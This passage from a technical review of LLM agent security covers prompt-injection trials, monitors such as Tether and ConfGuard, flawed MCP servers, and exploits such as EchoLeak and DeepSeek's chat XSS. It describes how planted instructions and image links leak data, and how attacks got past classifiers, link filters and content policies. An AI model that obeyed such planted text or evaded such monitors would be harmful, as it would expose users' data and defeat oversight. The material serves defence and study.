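The researchers tried five scenarios on seven models in April 2026. In four, the attacker wrote directly to the assistant to find out whether a program was listening on the server, read user records, delete a record, or trigger an operation that returns no visible response. In the fifth, the attacker planted an instruction in a concert review, and the assistant later read it while helping an innocent user. The table gives successes out of ten trials:

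| Model | Probe the server | Read records | Delete a record | No visible response | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

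The stricter prompt in the last column listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attempt, but it was still only an instruction to the model. With the original prompt, the planted review succeeded six times against Llama and five times against GPT-oss. With the stricter prompt, it succeeded ten times against Llama and never against GPT-oss. The researchers had also changed the planted text to get around the new rules, so the increase for Llama doesn't show that the stricter prompt made it more vulnerable.

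The ten trials for each scenario took place in one conversation, so they aren't independent. Claude's refusals grew shorter as the requests repeated, which suggests that earlier refusals influenced later ones. Ten failed attempts in one conversation are therefore weaker evidence of safety than ten failed attempts in separate conversations would be.

Even so, the application was the same in every row. A developer who tested it only with Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2 would have found no problem, but switching to Llama to save money would have exposed the user records.

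Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the application should validate the values the model supplies and build the address itself. The model would name a concert, and the application would check the name against its list and decide which page to request. They also recommend blocking the server's access to internal addresses it doesn't need and requiring proper authentication for administration services. They didn't test this design, but an identifier from a fixed list of concerts can't point to the administration service, whichever model chooses it.

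### Shell commands and system calls

That remedy works because a ticket assistant needs only one kind of page. But a coding agent usually needs a shell tool, whose argument is a command that can do almost anything.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) uses three commands to show why a command's text is a poor basis for deciding whether to allow it. An agent is allowed to read a company's confidential inventory and to upload a harmless status report. It uploads the report, copies the inventory over the report, and uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, but the second one leaks the inventory.

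A policy that takes earlier actions into account can tell the uploads apart if the agent has separate, typed tools for copying and uploading. Sistla and colleagues illustrate this with Dogwood, an AWS extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to past tool calls. A call to a copy tool has labelled fields for the source and destination, so a rule can forbid uploading any file that the agent copied from the inventory in the past 24 hours. With a general shell tool, the history contains only command text, so the rule has to specify the exact copying command and does not catch the same copy made with a different program.

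Typed tools don't fully solve the problem either, because the agent might copy the inventory to a temporary file and then copy that file over the report. Dogwood needs another rule for this longer chain. If *m* tools can copy data, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*^*k* patterns. Three such tools and chains of up to four copies require 120 patterns.

Tether handles both problems by observing what a command does:

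1. It runs the command in a temporary layer on top of the file system, so changes don't reach the real files.
2. It records the command's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, start a program or use the network. A proxy holds outgoing network requests.
3. It translates this record into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks the actions against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

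In Tether, each file carries a confidentiality label that spreads with every copy, much as labels do in FORGE, so one rule covers chains of copies of any length. Because system calls don't show exactly which data ended up where, Tether assumes that if a program reads one file and then writes another, the data moved between them.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two coding-agent benchmarks and compared Tether with Auto Mode, the model judge in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Auto Mode ran on Claude Sonnet 5, once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy as extra instructions:

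| Monitor | Attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Auto Mode missed attacks inside scripts because the command that starts a script doesn't show what the script will do. This is good evidence for observing effects, but the 100% result covers only runs in which Tether could trace and model every action, which excludes those with database queries or background programs. The researchers also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so it might do somewhat worse on unfamiliar tasks.

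With a false-alarm rate of 4.7%, Tether would block about 47 harmless runs for every attack if one run in a thousand were an attack. Many of these blocks would still justify asking the user, since 50 of the 74 false alarms involved unrequested changes to protected files. Another 17 involved reading secret or sensitive files, for example during a search of the whole disk.

In a separate test, an agent instructed to get past Tether succeeded in 40% of cases against an early version. The researchers fixed the gaps in the tracing that these attacks exposed, and after three iterations the success rate was zero. A second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope, so the zero, like the 100%, applies only to actions within that scope.

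Some harmful actions look normal at the level of system calls. An agent with permission to edit a program can insert a flaw into it, and the operating system records the same write as for a good edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a person or a model to inspect the content.

### Checking the values themselves

A content check needs independent information about what a value should be. For personal data, this can be a list of protected values and where each may go. An agent might need a customer's income to assess a loan, for instance, but have no right to pass it to a marketing service. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor on this principle in *The Claws in Plain Sight*.

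The monitor's verdict depends on the protected value, its source, the purpose of the task, the destination, and the field that would carry the value. All five come from records the model can't change. The developers register each tool's destination and permitted fields in advance, and the active task supplies the purpose. The verdict therefore doesn't change if the model's output includes a claim that a compliance rule requires the customer's income.

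Before a call runs, the monitor searches every argument for protected values and for values that registered functions derive from them. For example, if the company's software places customers with an income of $175,000 in a "premium" tier, the monitor can block the word "premium" in a marketing call even though the income is absent. A version of the monitor can prompt a person to confirm a call, and any later change to the arguments cancels the confirmation.

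In a small check with replayed calls, the monitor blocked all 12 prohibited calls in one set. In another set, it blocked all nine prohibited calls and allowed all three authorized ones. This confirms that the code follows its rules, but the calls were too few and too simple to estimate how often it would fail in use. The monitor doesn't recognize paraphrases, so it would allow a call in which the model described the customer as "a high earner".

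Instructions to the model were much less reliable. Dong and colleagues gave five models privacy rules along with misleading text that described the protected fields as required. The models copied protected values into the arguments in 40 of 90 sessions. Even with the strictest wording, they did so in 8 of 30 sessions.

For machine maintenance, the independent information can come from physics. Arunkumar and colleagues built ConfGuard around the rule that a machine's remaining life can't rise. It also checks what the agent decides to do. In their example, sensor data puts a machine's remaining life at 70 cycles, plus or minus about 28. The policy calls for immediate maintenance if the whole range is below 25 cycles and no action if it is all above 60. A range of 42 to 98 meets neither condition, so the policy calls for an inspection.

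Suppose a planted service bulletin leads the agent to order immediate maintenance, though the agent still correctly reports 70 cycles. A check on that number would pass, but ConfGuard rejects the order because the agent's decision differs from the policy's.

The researchers tested ConfGuard with an agent running Qwen3-14B, a small open model. They compared it with a provenance monitor of their own, written in the style of Progent. The table shows how often attacks succeeded:

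| Protection | Planted text changes the urgency | Planted text changes another field | Tampered sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive prompt only | 29% | 18% | 54% |
| Provenance monitor | 29% | 0% | 54% |
| ConfGuard | 0% | 16% | 12% |
| Both monitors | 0% | 0% | 12% |

The provenance monitor stopped planted part numbers and technician names because those values came from an untrusted document. It did not stop tampered sensor data, which arrived through a legitimate channel. ConfGuard stopped the tampered sensor data but missed the planted values, so the two work well together.

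ConfGuard's 0% follows from its design, as Arunkumar and colleagues acknowledge. It calculates the correct urgency with a fixed rule and rejects any other answer, so the model effectively no longer makes that decision. A check this strong is possible only where software can calculate the answer independently, and the shop has no formula for whether a customer's goods were faulty.

The check also depends on accurate data. When the researchers turned off the test for impossible changes and kept only the check on decisions, attacks using tampered sensor data succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for the defensive prompt alone. With the prompt alone, the model had sometimes hedged by ordering an inspection, but the check forced it to follow the false reading. Even the full set of tests has trouble with an attacker who shifts the readings gradually, because each accepted reading becomes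 part of the history that ConfGuard uses to judge the next one.

### Flaws inside tool servers

A permitted, correct value can still be dangerous if the tool that receives it has a flaw. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collects 53 published vulnerabilities in 45 MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to models. In 43 of them (81%), outside input reached a sensitive operation without adequate checks. Of these, 27 let an outsider add to an operating-system command, and nine gave access to files outside the intended folder. The rest involved server-side request forgery, code injection or SQL injection.

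Three quarters of the 53 took effect when a model called a tool. The servers were not malicious, and a gateway that permitted the tool would have forwarded the call.

Markdownify, a server with a tool that converts web pages to Markdown, had almost the same fault as TicketOracle. The tool's schema, the formal description of its arguments, requires the web address to be text. The code checked only that the address wasn't empty, so a request for an internal page passed both checks. The developers later restricted the tool to ordinary web addresses outside private networks, but a user pointed out ways around the new check.

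Incomplete repairs like this are fairly common. Four of the 41 fixes that Shi and colleagues examined left the flaw exploitable. The average fix changed about 204 lines of code in three or more files and took 37 days to appear, a long time to rely on a gateway alone.

A gateway can't easily replace validation inside the tool, because it checks a value before the tool has finished processing it. A file path may contain steps that lead out of the permitted folder, so the safe method is to resolve the path first and then check the final location. A web address may redirect to an internal one, and the redirect appears only when the program makes the request. Other software may also call the same tool without going through the gateway.

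Parameterized queries remain necessary because a gateway doesn't normally know how a tool builds its SQL. For applications where the model writes the whole query, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend a read-only database account, a list of permitted tables, and a parser that rejects destructive statements. Ocean had protection against writes from the start, but its review scores leaked because it had no equivalent of the table list.

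Shi and colleagues propose a different defense for servers that a company can't repair. They add warnings to the tool's description and ask the model to reconsider each call. In tests with GPT-4o, this reduced the share of attack cases with at least one success from 63.9% to 0.13%. This could be a useful stopgap, but it still depends on the model's judgement, and TicketOracle's results show how much that can vary between models.

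### Whether a strict schema is enough

Many of these failures involve an argument that accepts too much, such as any query, address or command. A developer might conclude that strict schemas would solve this by limiting each argument to a narrow type, format or list of values.

Using a narrow type is excellent advice where one fits the task. It would have protected TicketOracle with every model. It can also settle how the receiving program interprets a value, because a whole number can't contain an apostrophe or a piece of SQL. A schema alone achieves much less. Shi and colleagues found an input schema in all 1,856 MCP tools they examined, but a schema can require only that the input be text, as Markdownify's did.

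Some arguments, such as a customer's name or the body of an email, have to be free text. A schema can limit their length and exclude some characters, but the tool still has to handle the characters it allows correctly.

Schemas also do little to separate proper from improper uses of the same value. In Dong and colleagues' trials, the models put protected data in fields that the schema allowed. A developer could, and probably should, remove the income field from a marketing tool, but the model could still put the figure in a general "notes" field.

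Even the narrowest type leaves room for a wrong value, such as 12346 in place of 12345.

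## Which outputs count as actions

The policy layer examined the call with the wrong order number, so a better rule could have stopped it. But much of what a model generates never becomes a tool call. The shop's support assistant also writes replies to customers, summaries for staff and notes for its own later use. A policy layer examines each of these only if its designers count it as an action.

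### Where FORGE and AgentBoundary draw the line

In FORGE, actions are the events that have an outside effect or are security-sensitive. Palumbo and colleagues' typical examples are sending an email and making a web request. FORGE doesn't stop other events, but it records them and may count them against a later action.

The same text can be an action in one output and only a message in another. Suppose the model generates a web address. If the address is an argument in a call to a fetch tool, FORGE can hold the call. If the address is the location of an image in a chat reply, the reply counts only as a message, so the policy layer doesn't examine it, even though the customer's browser may request the address as soon as the reply appears.

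AgentBoundary, an open specification for recording what AI agents do to a company's live systems, uses a narrower definition. Its draft version 0.1 defines an action as a request to "mutate a production system" that comes from an agent or from a person working through one. Refunding a charge, updating a customer's record and emailing a customer all qualify, but querying a database or retrieving a record does not, because neither changes anything.

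Under the specification, a named and versioned policy evaluates each proposed action. It can allow the action, deny it, require approval or escalate it to a person. The system issues a receipt when the action finishes or when the policy or an approver blocks it. The receipt records who started the action, which model requested it, which policy evaluated it and what happened. It also contains a hash of the arguments, a value that would change if anyone altered them.

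### AgentBoundary's partial coverage

In a table comparing the specification with OWASP's 2023 list, AgentBoundary rates coverage of insecure output handling as partial. The policy layer evaluates the actions a model proposes, but the specification "doesn't validate LLM output sent to non-Action consumers." A non-action consumer is anything that receives model output that hasn't gone through the policy layer as an action, such as a web page, a log or a person.

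The rating depends on the second of four conformance levels:

| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1, logged | A valid receipt for every action, kept for at least 30 days |
| 2, policy-bound | The name and version of the policy that decided, and evidence of any required approval |
| 3, portable proof | Hashes that let an outsider check the receipt and the arguments |
| 4, tamper-evident | Rejection of changed arguments, reused approvals, unauthorized approvers and nonexistent policies |

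The levels describe how far an auditor can trust the receipts. Moving an application from Level 1 to Level 4 gives auditors better evidence about its actions, but its chat replies still go unexamined.

Even for actions, Level 2 doesn't require the policy to check the content. A policy that allowed every email to every customer would qualify, as long as the receipts identified the policy and an auditor could read it. If the model put a harmful script in one of those emails, the email would go out with a valid receipt. AgentBoundary acknowledges in its threat model that a receipt establishes only that an action was within policy, not that it was wise.

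Excluding read-only operations is reasonable for a record of changes, since agents probably read far more often than they write, but it leaves out leaks. When Ocean, the office assistant, returned confidential review scores, it changed nothing in the database, so the specification would not have required a receipt. AgentBoundary's table accordingly lists the disclosure of sensitive information as out of scope.

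The exclusion also requires developers to know which operations are read-only. The TicketOracle request that deleted a user was an action by AgentBoundary's definition, but a developer who sorted tools by name would have classified the fetch tool as read-only and attached no policy to it. The threat model makes operators responsible for this classification, and a tool without a policy leaves no receipt.

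Vendors declare their own conformance because version 0.1 has no certification body. A vendor can claim different levels for different kinds of action, such as Level 3 for code changes and Level 1 for payments. The project also offers an optional test suite, which runs ten scenarios and grades receipts at Levels 1 to 3, according to AgentBoundary's *Open spec and conformance suite for proving AI-initiated production actions*. It does not grade receipts at Level 4, which the specification recommends for production-grade compliance evidence.

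The advice on using the table gives the example of a Level 4 system that "covers" insecure output handling, without repeating that the coverage is partial. A customer who sees only the vendor's claim could easily conclude that someone has checked the replies.

### Microsoft's April 2026 assessment

Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2, 2026) presented the toolkit as security software for agents that act on their own. That month, Microsoft also published an assessment of version 1.1.0 against OWASP's 2023 categories. It found no risk fully mitigated, nine partly covered and one out of scope. The out-of-scope risk was model theft, which the toolkit can't prevent because it doesn't host models.

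This internal assessment is more convincing than a typical vendor's table because Microsoft scanned the code twice, cited the relevant lines, tried to bypass each protection and reported unfavorable results. For six of the ten risks, the toolkit contained detectors but didn't use them to block actions. For example, none of the adapters that connect the toolkit to agent frameworks ran the prompt-injection detector before a tool call.

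"Partly covered" is a broad category. It includes the lists of permitted tools, which the toolkit enforces. It also includes overreliance, where one of the listed measures is meant to block actions when the model's confidence is too low but never does, because no framework supplies a confidence value.

Microsoft also wrote in April that the toolkit addressed all ten risks on OWASP's separate list for agents. It based that claim on whether a capability existed. The assessment predicts that testing the claim with the same adversarial method would probably reveal similar gaps.

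Microsoft found the widest gaps in cleaning up output and protecting sensitive data. Five of them concern model output or its handling:

- A step that runs after each operation measures how much the output has changed from earlier output. It can raise an alert, but it always lets the output continue.
- The validator for generated code handles only Python. It looks for 17 dangerous imports and at least 22 dangerous function calls, among other flaws.
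- Nothing encodes output for display on a web page.
- Pattern checks apply to tool arguments but not to replies. The built-in patterns for personal data recognize only US Social Security numbers and credit card numbers.
- The audit log stores the full arguments of every tool call by default, including any passwords or personal data.

The code validator raises an error when it receives code in a language it doesn't support. This is better than approving the code, but it protects the application only if the surrounding software treats the error as a refusal.

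The audit log is the most awkward of these gaps because the security tool itself creates the leak. When the gateway blocks a call for containing a Social Security number, the log can still record that number. Microsoft prioritized this gap and called the log "the single most reliable disclosure vector" because it is on by default.

#### Why blocking on drift wouldn't help much

For the step that never blocks, Microsoft recommends a setting that would let it stop output whose drift score is too high. This would be easy to add, but the score is a poor measure of danger. The toolkit saves the first output as a baseline and compares later outputs with it:

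drift = 1 − similarity

The default drift threshold is 0.15. Drift is one minus similarity, and similarity is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. Suppose the first reply has 150 characters, and a later one repeats it exactly but adds a 40-character image link that leaks data. The similarity is 2 × 150 / (150 + 190), or about 0.88, so the drift is about 0.12 and the reply passes.

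If the assistant instead answers one customer about a refund and the next about a delivery date, the two replies share little text, so the drift will almost certainly exceed 0.15 even though both are harmless. The score may help detect when an agent with a repetitive task has started doing something else. But as a check on output handling, it would block ordinary conversation and miss a small malicious addition.

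### Later versions of the toolkit

Microsoft has changed the toolkit a lot since version 1.1.0. Its release notes, which run through version 4.1.0 (June 9, 2026), describe several features relevant to these gaps. Other changes appear in the newer specifications, including Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025). That draft is dated July 2025, but the release notes list it as new in version 3.6.0, from May 2026.

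| Gap in April 2026 | What the later documents describe |
|---|---|
| The step after execution never blocks | It still only reports drift, but a separate check on final output can block |
| Code validation covers only Python | Version 4.0.0 adds a scanner for code in a sandbox, with no languages named |
| No encoding for web pages | No built-in encoder, though a policy can now rewrite output |
| Pattern checks skip replies | Some adapters now scan replies |
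| Raw arguments in the audit log | Adapters must not log raw values that match patterns for personal data |

Whether a model's replies are scanned depends on which agent framework a company uses. The adapter for the CrewAI framework scans replies for blocked patterns. The adapter for Google's Agent Development Kit scans tool results, but none of its listed checks examines the model's reply. A company that moved an agent from CrewAI to Google's kit could therefore lose this protection even if its policy stayed the same.

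The logging rule covers only data that matches one of the contract's patterns, which are for Social Security numbers, email addresses and labelled credentials such as passwords. A home address matches none of these, so an adapter could log one and still comply. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* gives log entries an optional hash of the arguments, which could be stored in place of the arguments, but it also permits free-form fields that can hold the arguments in full.

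The largest change is a new policy layer, Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, which includes a checkpoint immediately before the application returns or publishes its final output. A policy there can block a reply or replace it with a redacted version, which could close the gap in reply checking. The layer's own telemetry omits prompts, tool arguments and model output by default, so it could avoid repeating the original logging problem. Microsoft still labels the specification a public preview.

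The checkpoint does nothing unless someone writes a policy for it. In the email example Microsoft published with the announcement, the only policy applies before tool calls, so no rule covers replies. The application also has to call the checkpoint and enforce its decision.

These documents are weaker evidence than the April assessment, because a specification describes what software should do, and Microsoft's earlier test found features that existed but didn't work. They suggest that Microsoft has partly closed the gaps in reply checking and logging. Developers still have to encode output for web pages themselves. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* still states that the toolkit governs what agents do, not what they "think or say", and recommends a separate layer for filtering output.

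### Six outputs at the boundary

The table shows, for each of six kinds of output, whether a check on tool calls would inspect it and whether it counts as an action under AgentBoundary's definition.

| Output | Would a tool-call check see it? | An action under AgentBoundary 0.1? |
|---|---|---|
| A chat reply that makes a browser fetch something | No, the browser sends the request | No |
| A read-only database query | Yes, if the model runs it through a tool | No, the specification excludes reads |
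| A note saved to the agent's memory | Only if the agent saves it through a tool | Unclear, since memory may not count as a production system |
| A line in a log | No, the surrounding software writes it | Probably not |
| A saved file that another program runs later | It sees the save but not the later run | The save may count, if it changes a production system |
| Advice that a person follows | No | No, unless the person acts through a governed tool |

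A "yes" means only that the check can examine the output. The check on Ocean's queries ran on every one and still allowed the query that revealed the review scores.

Whether saving to memory counts as an action depends on how the developer built the agent. In one application, the model may call a tool to save a note. In another, the framework may save the whole conversation after each turn without any request from the model, so the same note bypasses a tool-call check. The Agent Control Standard's separate hook for memory would cover both kinds of save if the platform supports it.

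When an agent saves a script, the policy check can examine the file's name and contents. But a scheduled job may run the script later with the company's database credentials, when the agent is no longer involved. A policy can restrict saves by destination, for example by requiring approval for any file saved to the folder the scheduler uses, but the policy writer has to know about the scheduler.

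Advice is the hardest kind of output to cover with a policy check. If the assistant writes "this customer is owed 450 dollars" and an employee enters the refund by hand, the refund system receives an ordinary request from someone with permission to make it. The request doesn't show that a model supplied the amount. A company could require approval for every refund of that size, but that rule would apply to employees' refunds whether or not a model had suggested them.

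Two outputs that look harmless separately can also cause harm together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a customer database and post to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It reads the customer list and posts it in a public channel. Under AgentBoundary, the read leaves no receipt. The post may leave one, but that receipt wouldn't show where the list came from.

### Treating replies and writes as actions

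One response is to count the outputs that matter as actions. Agenra, the policy layer with a proved core, does this through "sinks", places where data leaves the task. Developers declare each sink in the policy. (Elsewhere the word means the point where text takes effect.) Shivakumar and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that all relevant sends, writes, delegations and protected responses pass through a declared sink.

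Suppose the shop declares its chat window as a sink that accepts only public data. The assistant reads a confidential supplier contract and drafts a reply that combines a standard greeting with a price from the contract. Agenra gives the combination the higher sensitivity of its sources:

sensitivity(reply) = max(public, confidential) = confidential

Agenra blocks the reply because the chat window doesn't accept confidential data. The same mechanism can cover memory writes and messages to other agents. It works well against leaks because a secret keeps its label even if the model rewords it.

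A policy check can permit a reply that is unsafe for the program that receives it. For example, if the assistant summarizes a public web page and copies a script from it, the reply passes because every source is public. A rule could reject replies that depend on untrusted sources, but it would block almost every reply from an assistant that answers questions about customers' emails.

The same difficulty arises with the final answers in FORGE's trials that recommended the attacker's hotel. If those answers had counted as actions, the policy layer would have checked them, but it would still have needed a way to tell a planted recommendation from a genuine one. Both depend on untrusted hotel listings, the source of the hotel information.

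A policy layer could try to fix the text instead of blocking it, since Microsoft's newer checkpoint can replace a reply. That works for removing an account number from every reply, but not for encoding in general, because the layer would have to know every destination and how each one interprets text, which would duplicate the consumers' work.

Checking replies also interferes with streaming, in which a chat window displays words as the model generates them. Unless the application holds the text back, the customer's browser receives most of a reply before the check on the complete text finishes. The Agent Governance Toolkit documentation includes an example in which the host application collects streamed output itself. Waiting for the full reply matters little for a bank statement but is more noticeable in a long conversation.

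### Protecting each consumer

The other response, which OWASP recommends, is to keep the set of actions unchanged and make every consumer safe to send text to. OWASP refers developers to its Application Security Verification Standard, a general checklist for web software, for the details of validation and encoding.

The main advantage of encoding text at display is that the protection doesn't depend on how the text arrived. If the shop's page template encodes everything it displays, it treats a model's reply, a customer's own message and an old record the same way. Encoding also works when nobody has classified the reply as an action, so it is the natural remedy for the first row of the boundary table.

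Microsoft argues against relying on separate controls of this kind because its customers had spread classifiers, validation and custom checks throughout their code, leaving security teams with no single place to write or audit the rules. Microsoft was promoting its own alternative, but the complaint is plausible because no central log records the omission when developers add a new page and forget to encode its output.

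That complaint applies less to protection built into a shared consumer. If all of a company's agents display text through one page template, developers write the encoding once. Fragmentation is worse when each agent has its own copy of the rules.

A more serious objection is that a consumer has information about how it will interpret text but not about what the agent read before writing it. In Microsoft's example, a credential for posting to Slack is safe for sharing a meeting summary but becomes dangerous after the agent opens a confidential document. Even if the resulting message were encoded and displayed correctly, it would still reveal the secret. Likewise, a correctly displayed message in the shop's chat window would still reveal the supplier's price.

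Insecure output handling, as OWASP defines it, is better addressed by securing the component that consumes the output, because only that component determines whether text is treated as a command. A policy check on replies is better suited to protecting confidentiality, where the agent's history matters. An application that needs both could have the policy layer decide whether a reply may be sent and have the page encode any reply it receives.

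Developers have to identify each place that receives model output, whether they are declaring sinks for Agenra or following OWASP. If the shop doesn't tell its policy writers or web developers about a new weekly report that copies chat replies into a spreadsheet, nobody will check or encode the text for that spreadsheet.

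## Output that other software displays, runs or logs

The weekly spreadsheet, like many other programs, acts on a model's text without receiving a tool call. A browser interprets markup, a template engine evaluates expressions, a terminal responds to control characters, and a build system runs code. Ordinary application code passes the text to these programs, which process it automatically, so a policy layer that checks only tool calls does not inspect it.

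### Chat windows and web pages

Browsers build pages from HTML, which can contain scripts as well as text. They run the scripts and load any images from the addresses in the HTML. Many chat windows let the model write in Markdown, a simpler notation for bold text, links and images, and convert it to HTML before display.

A script in a page usually has the same access as the page's own code. It can read what the user sees and often the token that keeps the user signed in. An image can do much less, but its address can carry information. If a browser requests `photo.png?note=hello` from a server, the server's log will contain the word "hello". If a model writes an image address with a confidential number in place of "hello", whoever runs the server receives that number when the browser requests the image, and the user sees at most a broken image.

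#### A script in DeepSeek's chat

Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI* describes how the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested DeepSeek's chat website soon after the company released its R1-Lite model. He asked the model for a list of strings that testers use to look for cross-site scripting. The model wrote the list, and the browser ran one of the strings.

The model had answered the question correctly. The fault was in the website, which put the answer into the page without encoding it.

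Rehberger then put instructions in a file, since users might upload documents that someone else wrote. The model followed the instructions and wrote a script that could read the user's sign-in token. An attacker needed only that token to take over the account. The demonstration only displayed the token on the user's own screen. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day after exchanging messages with Rehberger.

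Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian classify this as reflected cross-site scripting, in which the script runs as soon as the site returns it. They add that an application could also save such a reply in a ticket, report or chat history, and the script would then run when someone else opened it. That could be worse for the shop, because an employee who reviews a customer's chat probably has more access than the customer.

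A later record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists script execution in DeepSeek R1 through V3.1, but on a separate domain from the chat site. The record is marked as disputed because some third parties consider the behaviour intended. Browsers normally prevent a page on one domain from reading data stored by another, so a script there shouldn't be able to read the chat site's sign-in token. A separate domain is a sensible place to preview model-written web pages, as long as it holds no sensitive data.

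#### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how an outsider could have exploited it by emailing an employee instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email along with internal files. Its reply would include an image whose address contained confidential text, and the employee's browser would request the image without a click.

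Copilot couldn't send email on its own, so a rule about outgoing email would have had nothing to block. A check on tool calls might have examined the retrieval, but the employee had permission to read those files.

Microsoft had three safeguards in place, and the researchers found a way past each:

| Safeguard | What it examined | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Whether incoming text looked like an attack | The email read like a request to a human colleague |
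| Link filter | Links in Copilot's reply | It recognized one Markdown notation for links but not another |
| Content security policy | The domain of each image | An approved Microsoft service would fetch other addresses on request |

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, in a record that GCVE (2025) reproduces. Microsoft filed it under a standard weakness type for output that a program fails to make safe for a downstream component. That description is very close to OWASP's definition of improper output handling.

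Aim Security reported the flaw privately in early 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May. According to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*, Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw and that users didn't need to do anything. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, but that description seems too strong because only researchers are known to have carried out the attack. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger traces leaks through images back to Bing Chat, an earlier Microsoft product.

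The reply in EchoLeak depended on both an untrusted email and confidential files, the combination that FORGE's rule blocks in outgoing email. Applying the same rule to Copilot's replies would also block many legitimate ones, because combining outside emails with internal files is a large part of what an office assistant is for.

#### SearchLeak a year later

Microsoft patched a similar flaw in 2026. The security company Varonis found a way to leak data through Copilot's search feature if an employee clicked a link (Taler, 2026, *SearchLeak*). The link contained a prompt, which Copilot followed as soon as the page opened. According to The Next Web, filters for suspicious links were unlikely to flag it because it pointed to a genuine Microsoft address.

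Copilot's software wrapped each reply so that the browser would treat it as plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing it. While the reply was still streaming, the browser interpreted the unfinished text as HTML and requested the image, so the data left before the wrapping took effect. The remedy is to encode each piece of text before the browser receives it.

The content security policy failed for the same reason as in EchoLeak. It allowed images from Bing, and a Bing service would fetch an outside address on request.

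#### Browser controls and their limits

Output encoding would have stopped the script in DeepSeek's chat. If the website had replaced each `<` with `&lt;`, the browser would have displayed the test strings as text. But a chat window that encodes everything can't show bold text or tables, so many applications use a sanitizer, which keeps harmless markup and removes the rest. A sanitizer that permits images doesn't stop a leak like EchoLeak, because the image is valid HTML.

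A content security policy can restrict images and other content as well as scripts, but it approves domains without checking what each request contains. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past the policy through an approved domain that relayed requests. Taler recommends checking the list of approved domains for any service that fetches URLs supplied by users. The policy also doesn't normally stop a user from clicking a link that carries data in its URL.

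The third control restricts remote content. Microsoft (2025) lists images, clickable links, tool calls and covert channels as routes for leaking data. It prefers fixed rules that block a route completely over classifiers that catch most attacks. After Rehberger reported an image leak, Microsoft blocked that technique and looked for variants, including some untrusted links. SearchLeak shows that it is hard to find every variant in a large product.

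A smaller application can be stricter. The shop's assistant probably never has to show an image from an outside server. To show a product, the model could write a product number and the shop's software could look up the photo in its own catalogue, so the model couldn't choose the image's address. Links are harder to restrict because customers may need them, but the software could allow only links to the shop's own pages.

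Some desktop programs also run browser technology, and a script in them may have more access than it would on a website. OSV's *CVE-2025-58768* describes a flaw in DeepChat, an open-source platform for AI agents. When DeepChat displayed a diagram with malicious content, that content could run a script, which could then use an internal channel to run commands on the user's computer. An earlier fix for the scripting flaw was incomplete. Removing the page's access to commands would have limited the damage even if the scripting flaw remained.

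### Templates and documents

Companies often generate emails and reports from templates, which are files with placeholders. A template might begin `Dear {{ name }}`, and a program called a template engine replaces the placeholder with the customer's name. Many engines can also evaluate expressions, so `{{ 2 + 3 }}` produces 5.

Suppose the shop's assistant writes a paragraph that contains `{{ 2 + 3 }}`, perhaps because a customer asked how templates work. If the shop's software passes the paragraph to the template engine as the value for a placeholder, the customer sees `{{ 2 + 3 }}` as the model wrote it. If the software pastes the paragraph into the template before running the engine, the engine runs the expression as code and the customer sees 5.

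Some template engines let an expression go beyond harmless arithmetic and reach much more of the surrounding program. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an agent application that used the model's reply directly as a template in Jinja2, a Python template engine. A user could get the model to write an expression that ran a command on the server. The reply did not need to contain a tool request, because the application evaluated replies as part of its normal operation.

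The remedy, as with a parameterized query, is for developers to write the template and pass model output into it only as a value. Many template engines also have a restricted mode that limits what expressions can access, which is worth using if users must be able to write their own templates. This mode protects less well than a fixed template because its designers have to anticipate every way an expression could escape the restrictions.

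A document built from a fixed template can still be unsafe. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a model writes parts of a marketing email, and someone manipulates it into including a script that runs in any recipient's email program that is vulnerable. The template engine can treat the script as an ordinary value and deliver it intact unless the software encodes the value for HTML. Some engines do this automatically, and others do it only if a developer turns the feature on.

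XML files, a common format for exchanging data, have a similar problem. They can contain references that make the program opening them load another file or fetch a URL. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian suggest that a model could write such a file and an unsafe parser could act on it, though they present this as a constructed scenario, not a documented case. Developers can avoid the problem by turning off external references in the parser.

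### Terminals, logs and spreadsheets

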